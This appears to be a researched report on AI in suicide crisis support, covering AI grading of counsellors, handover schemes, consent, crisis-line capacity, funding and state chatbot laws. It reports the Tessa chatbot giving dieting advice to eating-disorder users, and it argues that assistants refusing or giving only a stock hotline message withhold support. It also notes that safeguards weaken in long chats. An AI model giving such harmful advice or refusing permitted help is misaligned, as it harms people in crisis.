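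Reviewing every conversation should reveal patterns that a small sample would miss, such as a counsellor who rarely asks about suicide late in a shift. But ReflexAI doesn't report how often its grades match those of human reviewers. If the software misjudged one conversation in 20, it would have misgraded about 2,100 of the study's 41,993 interactions. Empathy is particularly hard to grade, since even trained observers of crisis calls agreed only moderately about it.

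Counsellors may also start writing to get higher grades from the software. If a set phrase raises their grades, they have a reason to use it with everyone, and texters tend to dislike templates. Supervisors can reduce this risk by using the grades to choose which conversations to review themselves, and by letting counsellors challenge a grade.

Lyssn's *The Use of Voice-Based AI in 988 Crisis Counseling* describes a trial of software that gives counsellors feedback on how they assess suicide risk. The trial may provide better evidence, but Lyssn sponsors it and makes the software, so other researchers should check the results.

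### Tessa, Koko and Loris

In spring 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association told its helpline staff, who had recently voted to unionise, that the helpline would close. The association planned to offer a chatbot called Tessa, although it denied that Tessa was a replacement. Researchers had designed and tested Tessa as a prevention programme with replies written in advance. At the end of May, users reported that Tessa was giving them advice on dieting and weight loss, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association took it offline.

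The company that ran Tessa had added generative AI, so the chatbot could produce replies that the researchers had never written or tested. The earlier evidence did not apply to this version and had never shown that Tessa could do a helpline's job. The helpline was also closing, so people lost the alternative they would have needed when the chatbot failed.

Koko, whose referral trial had promising results, caused a different kind of dispute in January 2023, when its co-founder Rob Morris announced that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had helped write replies to about 4,000 people. Koko's volunteers could edit an AI draft or send it as it was. Morris said that people rated these replies more highly than those volunteers wrote alone, but that the replies stopped working once people learned a machine had helped.

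Critics objected that the recipients had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Morris answered that a note on the messages had mentioned the bot. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn’t Fully Human*, describes the test as taking place without informed consent, but cites a different study, about getting people to use crisis services. Labeling every message would still not give recipients a choice beforehand. A volunteer who decides to use AI also can't consent for the person who receives the message.

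Crisis Text Line's mistake was to share anonymised conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company it had created, which used the data to develop customer service software. Crisis Text Line did not sell the data, but it expected a share of the profits to help fund its work. Neville recounts that journalists reported the arrangement in 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it after a public outcry. Anonymising the data did not settle the objection, because people had written to the service for help, not to improve a commercial product.

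### Keeping it assistance

**The helper can ignore the AI's suggestions.** Among supporters in the HAILEY trial whose use of the AI tool researchers could classify, 22% never consulted it. They also wrote the least empathic replies, but this doesn't show that making the tool compulsory would help, because they chose not to use it and may have put less effort into the task. Suggestions can become compulsory in practice if a second AI system grades counsellors on whether they write the kind of reply the first one suggests. Peer specialists who talked to Peng and colleagues worried that relying on AI would gradually erode their skills and weaken the authority of lived experience.

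**The person knows about it.** Telling people that a service uses AI may deter some of them. In an Australian survey that Neville cites, about half of respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. But that is also a reason to tell them, since many would evidently want to know. Before the conversation, the service could briefly explain whether AI orders the queue, suggests wording or reviews the chat. People should be able to refuse AI-written wording without losing their place in the queue. Trans Lifeline, a crisis line for transgender people, goes further and promises that AI plays no part in its support.

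**Conversations stay protected.** An official policy is not enough if helpers use other tools on their own initiative. Some Crisis Text Line volunteers told Neville that they looked up advice in ChatGPT, and one pasted in parts of real conversations. The person in crisis would not know that their words had gone to another company. Services should clearly ban this, but also ask why volunteers do it and offer a safe alternative. LLUMI is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers, which keeps conversations in-house, but staff would still need rules on who can read them and for how long.

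A service that adopts an AI tool should not cut staff because of it. In 2020, the US Lifeline could answer only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to Swaminathan and colleagues. If a tool saves counsellors time, they can use that time to answer more of the people who would otherwise give up. The service should track how many people get a reply and how long everyone waits, including those the software ranks as less urgent. It also needs enough trained people to keep answering when the software fails.

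## When should an assistant hand over to people, and to whom?

An AI assistant should involve other people sooner and more firmly as the danger rises, and it should keep talking to the user until one of them has answered. Most specialists would accept this. They disagree about how long an assistant should support someone who refuses a referral, and about whether anyone should send help that a person doesn't want. More handovers would mean more work for crisis lines that already have trouble hiring staff.

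### The community-helper proposal

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, propose that assistants act like community helpers, such as trained teachers and religious leaders. They set out six principles:

1. Investigate warning signs by asking directly about risk, and respond in proportion.
2. Stay supportive before and during a referral, without encouraging over-reliance.
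3. Look for next steps together, choosing ones that are feasible and culturally familiar.
4. Offer initial support if the person wants it, such as writing a safety plan or practising a call to a crisis line.
5. Reduce stigma by discussing difficult topics openly.
6. Be open about limitations and privacy, and say that trained people are more reliable.

The third principle goes back to a 1971 paper by Snyder, who opposed making formal referral the standard procedure and wanted helpers to use the routes troubled people already take to find help. For someone whose crisis began with an eviction, that might mean suggesting a housing charity before a therapist.

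Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some companies make their assistants refuse, or send a standard hotline message, mainly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. They call this unacceptable because it withholds support at the worst moment. A teenager who is telling someone about a crisis for the first time may feel dismissed by a standard message and not try again. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest that governments consider a "safe harbour", which would protect developers from liability if they can show that their product follows agreed guidelines on crisis support.

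Their conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They cite the study of Bing users and screening tools to show that cold referrals can backfire, but that study can't establish that the referrals did any harm. They also offer little evidence about companies' motives. A company might refuse because it fears being sued or because it doesn't trust its model to answer safely. They cite no trial of an assistant in the community-helper role, which they recommend only for adults and older adolescents.

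Seven of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of the writing, and two work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper discloses both affiliations. Microsoft, as a maker of chatbots, would benefit from a safe harbour, and LivingWorks would benefit if more people adopted the community-helper model. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they mean independent researchers should test the proposal before any government bases legal protection on it.

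### The case for keeping it short

In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances interviews Ursula Whiteside of Now Matters Now, who has had suicidal thoughts herself. Whiteside wants chatbots to say "I'm a machine" whenever a user mentions suicidal thoughts, to redirect people consistently to trusted humans and crisis lines, and to become more directive as distress rises. Frances thinks companies have already made chatbots too engaging. Neither sets a time limit, but an assistant that followed Whiteside's advice would keep crisis conversations fairly short.

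One reason to hand over to people is that assistants' safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a warning from Common Sense Media that an empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying human help that could save a life. Whiteside says suicidal thinking can bring relief, which teaches the brain to return to it. She believes chatbots can become part of this loop.

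Kaveladze and colleagues argue that some people have no one else to talk to when they turn to an assistant, so it should keep the conversation open for anyone who sees it as their best available resource. Ending the conversation doesn't connect them with a person either, since nobody in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline.

Whiteside compares suicidal thinking to tunnel vision, in which people struggle to see solutions or remember how they coped before. Someone in that state may misjudge whether the assistant is their best resource, and may have forgotten a sister who would pick up the phone.

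The two positions overlap. Whiteside also says chatbots should act as "bridges", and she wants them to share coping steps and stories from people who survived. Kaveladze and colleagues also want assistants to recommend emergency care when someone needs it, even if the user objects. The remaining question is mostly an empirical one about whether another ten minutes of support makes a person more or less likely to contact somebody. Until someone measures that, the length of a conversation matters less than whether the assistant keeps returning to who else could help. An assistant that does so can stay for an hour, but it becomes the substitute Whiteside fears if it only sympathises.

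Frances disagrees more sharply with Kaveladze and colleagues about liability. He doesn't trust OpenAI to improve voluntarily and sees lawsuits as one of the few pressures that work on it. A safe harbour would weaken that pressure, and might protect a company whose assistant followed every guideline and still did harm. Kaveladze and colleagues ask for independent audits, which would reduce that risk if the auditors could see what happened to users as well as what the assistant wrote.

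### A graded handover

Both sides want the response to match the danger, just as forum moderators respond according to levels of urgency. The table combines their advice with current company practice and the evidence on referral. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole.

| Who helps | What triggers it | Consent | If the person refuses or nobody is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, for now | Distress or passing thoughts of suicide, with no plan or intent when asked | The person can stop or change the subject | Leave the offer open and ask again if anything changes |
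| A friend, relative or peer group | Thoughts that keep returning, or nobody else knows | The person chooses whom to tell and what to say | Ask what stands in the way, then suggest someone else or a warmline |
| A crisis line | A plan, some intent, or doubt about staying safe | The person makes contact and approves anything the assistant passes on | Keep talking, work on safety for the next few hours and try a second service |
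| A trusted contact | Serious danger, if the person has set up an alert | Both people agree in advance | Help the person message someone directly, or go back to the crisis line |
| Emergency services | The person has acted or is about to | Ask the person to call, or to get someone nearby to call | Keep urging it, ask who is close by and stay in the conversation |

These levels describe what someone needs now and don't predict what they will do. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people can move towards a crisis and back within one conversation, and that nobody can predict a suicide attempt with any certainty. Earlier attempts are among the best indicators of risk, but an assistant usually doesn't know about them. If the person mentions one, the assistant has good reason to suggest the crisis line sooner.

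The levels can also overlap. Someone who is waiting for a crisis line can message a friend at the same time.

Suppose Omar writes at two in the morning that he has a plan to kill himself at the weekend. The assistant suggests a crisis line, but he says he tried one last year and gave up waiting. Repeating the number would be pointless, so the assistant asks whether he is safe tonight and whether he could put some distance between himself and what he has thought of using. He agrees to leave it with his flatmate, and the assistant helps him work out what to tell the flatmate. Then the assistant asks whether he would text the line this time and keep the chat open while he waits. If he says instead that he has already harmed himself, the assistant asks him to call an ambulance or wake the flatmate, and leaves everything else for later.

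A real warm handover would go further. With Omar's permission, the assistant would send the counsellor a few lines that he had read and approved, so that he didn't have to start again. Participants at the March 2026 workshop called this a core design problem that remains largely unsolved. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handovers worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. But that study found a correlation in a children's clinic with mental health staff on site, a very different setting from a chatbot referring someone to a phone line.

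Google has made a smaller improvement. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced in *An update on our mental health work* that Gemini would show a "one-touch" panel from which a user in a possible suicidal crisis can call, text or chat with a hotline. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This removes a step, but the counsellor still knows nothing about the person when they connect.

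### Sending help without consent

Crisis counsellors can send emergency services to someone without their consent, which is called "active rescue". This is easiest to justify when a person has already acted and may soon be unable to speak or change their mind. The objection is that people who fear active rescue keep quiet. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that it can be especially fraught for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they don't want to be held in a psychiatric hospital. Trans Lifeline therefore doesn't call the police or an ambulance unless the caller agrees.

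There seems to be no study comparing how callers fare under the two policies, but an example shows what one would need to measure. Suppose 1,000 people would tell a service that they are about to act, and sending help saves 2% of those who tell it. If the policy makes 300 of them too afraid to tell, sending help saves 14 of the remaining 700. But the 300 get no conversation, and if talking would have saved more than 14 of them, or about one in 21, the policy causes more deaths than it prevents. Nobody knows the real figures, and they probably differ between groups. A policy that helps callers in general could harm transgender callers if a larger share of them would stay silent.

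An assistant has less to go on than a counsellor on the phone, and it may not know where the person is. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that even among people at high risk, only three or four in every hundred will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If software wrongly sent the police to 1% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, that would be 12,000 unnecessary visits a week.

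OpenAI has published the most detailed rules of any large AI company, and they differ from those of crisis lines.

| Service | Whom it may contact without agreement at the time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 988 | Emergency services | The counsellor, usually following the centre's policy |
| Trans Lifeline | Nobody | The caller |
| ChatGPT, adult at risk of suicide | A trusted contact, if the user has already named one | Trained reviewers, after software flags the chat |
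| ChatGPT, teenager with a linked parent account | The parents | Trained reviewers, after software flags the chat |
| ChatGPT, user who may harm others | The police | OpenAI, after further investigation |

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes police referrals only for an imminent and credible risk to other people. The position on minors is less clear. Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* quotes OpenAI as saying it would try a distressed minor's parents first, then contact the authorities if harm was imminent. *Our commitment to community safety* mentions only parents. OpenAI should clarify whether it would also contact the authorities, because a frightened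 15-year-old needs to know that before deciding what to type.

Telling parents can also do harm. A teenager may be in crisis because of what happens at home, or because their parents don't know they are gay. OpenAI says it shares only the information parents need to support the teenager's safety, but parents still learn from the alert that something is wrong.

### Agreeing in advance

Naming a trusted contact in advance avoids part of the dilemma, because the user consents while they are well enough to think about it. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that an adult with a personal account can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects what looks like a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. Trained reviewers then read the conversation and decide whether to send the alert. The alert contains no part of the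 chat, only a statement that suicide came up in a worrying way and a request to check in.

The warning to the user matters as much as the alert to their contact. ChatGPT also encourages the user to write to the contact themselves, and OpenAI says it suggests ways to begin, so some people may get in touch before an alert is sent. OpenAI promises that reviewers won't see a conversation for this purpose unless the user has been warned. Users can remove their contact in settings at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether they can stop an alert once the review has begun.

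The feature is too slow for emergencies. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour, and users can name only one contact, who might be asleep. OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone for their safety. The feature also doesn't cover shared work or school accounts.

Most importantly, the feature does nothing for people who haven't set it up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The company also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts, and that the feature didn't yet work in voice mode. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it would be ideal to offer it to all users before any emergency. She is surely right, since naming a contact is much easier when you aren't in crisis.

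Members of Whiteside's peer groups, who already knew how much other people could help them, asked for something like this in focus groups earlier in 2026. Lockman, the psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. To name a contact, they would have to ask someone for help, and they are afraid of being a burden. An assistant could suggest how to raise the subject, for example by offering to be the friend's contact in return.

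### Could crisis lines cope?

If 5% of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate contacted a crisis line, it would receive 60,000 more contacts a week. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that 988 has often received close to 700,000 or more calls, texts and chats a month since late 2025. That is about 160,000 a week, so the extra contacts would add more than a third.

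But ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and 988 serves only the United States. If a fifth of them are American, the increase would be 12,000 a week, or about 7.5%. KFF found that 988's volume grew by 15% in a year, so this is roughly six months of growth at that rate. Some of these people would also have contacted 988 without prompting.

But the increase would probably fall mostly on 988's text and chat services, since people who write to an assistant are likely to prefer writing to a counsellor, and these services receive far fewer contacts than the phone line. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog, counts 119,747 texts and 92,936 chats in September 2025, or about 50,000 a week together. Another 12,000 a week would increase that total by nearly a quarter, and another 60,000 would more than double it.

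988 also copes less well with surges in texts and chats than with surges in calls. Counsellors answered about 90% of calls in September 2025, and the average wait for a call never exceeded 39 seconds in any month from July 2022. For texts, the monthly average ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Twelve minutes is a long wait for someone whom an assistant has just spent half an hour persuading to write. In one month, counsellors answered only 70% of chats. Officials blamed the poor results of June and July 2024 on a jump in texts and chats, and another dip in summer 2025 on more texts and longer conversations. Some contacts go unanswered because people change their minds and leave the queue, rather than because of understaffing.

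Reaching a counsellor may not be enough. National backup centres handled most texts and chats over the whole period, and their counsellors know less about local services. The Veterans Crisis Line answered calls in 8.6 seconds on average in fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026), but GAO's *Helping Veterans in Crisis is More than Just Taking the Initial Call* (2026) raises concerns about what happens after the first contact.

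Services can also close and reopen. The government closed 988's specialised line for LGBTQ young people in July 2025, when it accounted for about a tenth of all contacts. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026) covers its return in October 2026, and KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that use recovered quickly. An assistant working from old information would have sent teenagers to the line while it was closed, and might not mention it now that it has reopened.

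### Who should pay?

The main federal grants that GAO lists for running 988 and building up its centres total about $1.14 billion. The line received 19.1 million contacts between July 2022 and September 2025, so the grants come to roughly $60 a contact. This estimate is crude because it leaves out state money and the grants don't cover exactly the same period. At that rate, 12,000 more contacts a week would cost about $37 million a year, and 60,000 more about $187 million.

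Google has promised helplines around the world $30 million over three years. The money is welcome, but it is voluntary and temporary, so a centre can't safely use it to hire permanent staff. State funding is uneven. Only 12 states have passed laws to fund 988 through phone charges, and many of those charges are under 45 cents a month per line. In a 2025 survey, 89% of centre leaders reported difficulty finding the money or other resources to hire staff.

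Whiteside argues that AI companies should put some of their enormous funding into services like 988 so that people are ready to take direct handovers. The companies could pay a monthly charge per user, modelled on the phone charge. If ChatGPT has 160 million American users (a fifth of the 800 million used in the 2025 estimate), about 2 cents a month for each would cover the $37 million.

Charging companies for each referral would be a mistake, because it would give them a reason to refer fewer people. Charging them by number of users would avoid this, and paying the money into a public fund would keep a crisis line from depending on one company. Governments should still pay for the basic service. Most of 988's growth has causes other than these referrals, including advertising campaigns and greater public awareness, and people in crisis shouldn't lose help because a technology company has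 had a bad year.

### What the law requires

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count 12 American states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in the other nine states take effect in 2027. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, finds 12 such laws in 11 states and another six laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots. The totals differ partly because Moen, who was writing for an app maker's website, included only laws he could read in an official source.

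All 12 states counted by Tobey and colleagues require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer them to crisis or mental health services. These states also require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to repeat this at least every three hours. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their crisis protocol.

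It isn't always clear which products these laws cover. Most apply to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over many conversations. That wording was written with companion apps in mind, but it could also describe a general assistant with a memory. Five states use broader wording that covers any bot simulating human conversation. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to shape the rules to exempt some of their key products. Someone in crisis needs the same protection whichever kind of chatbot they use.

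Newer laws focus on children. In September 2026, California passed a set of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). New York followed in October with a wider ban on certain chatbot behaviour towards children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Session limits may reduce dependence, but a company that applies them has to make sure they don't cut off a child in crisis mid-sentence.

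A compulsory notice is a reasonable minimum, but the evidence on referral supports doing much more. A company can comply by making a cold referral, without asking whether the person is in danger, what puts them off calling or whether anyone answered. The notice requirement doesn't prevent a company from doing more, but other rules might. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion bot that could foreseeably provide "mental health services", with narrow exceptions. A cautious lawyer might decide that helping a 16-year-old write a safety plan counts as a mental health service, and advise the company to show only the number. Partnership on AI warns that legal mandates may contradict one another or lack evidence.

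Oregon's law comes closest to the research. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the assistant has to provide "additional intervention", which the company must base on clinical best practice and expertise. Colorado and Georgia also require a procedure for repeated or severe signs of crisis. These laws at least provide for cases where the first referral fails, which happens often, but nobody yet knows how companies will comply.

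From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A company could report this number without knowing whether anyone got through. It would be more useful to ask a sample of consenting users, a few days later, whether they contacted anyone and whether that person helped.
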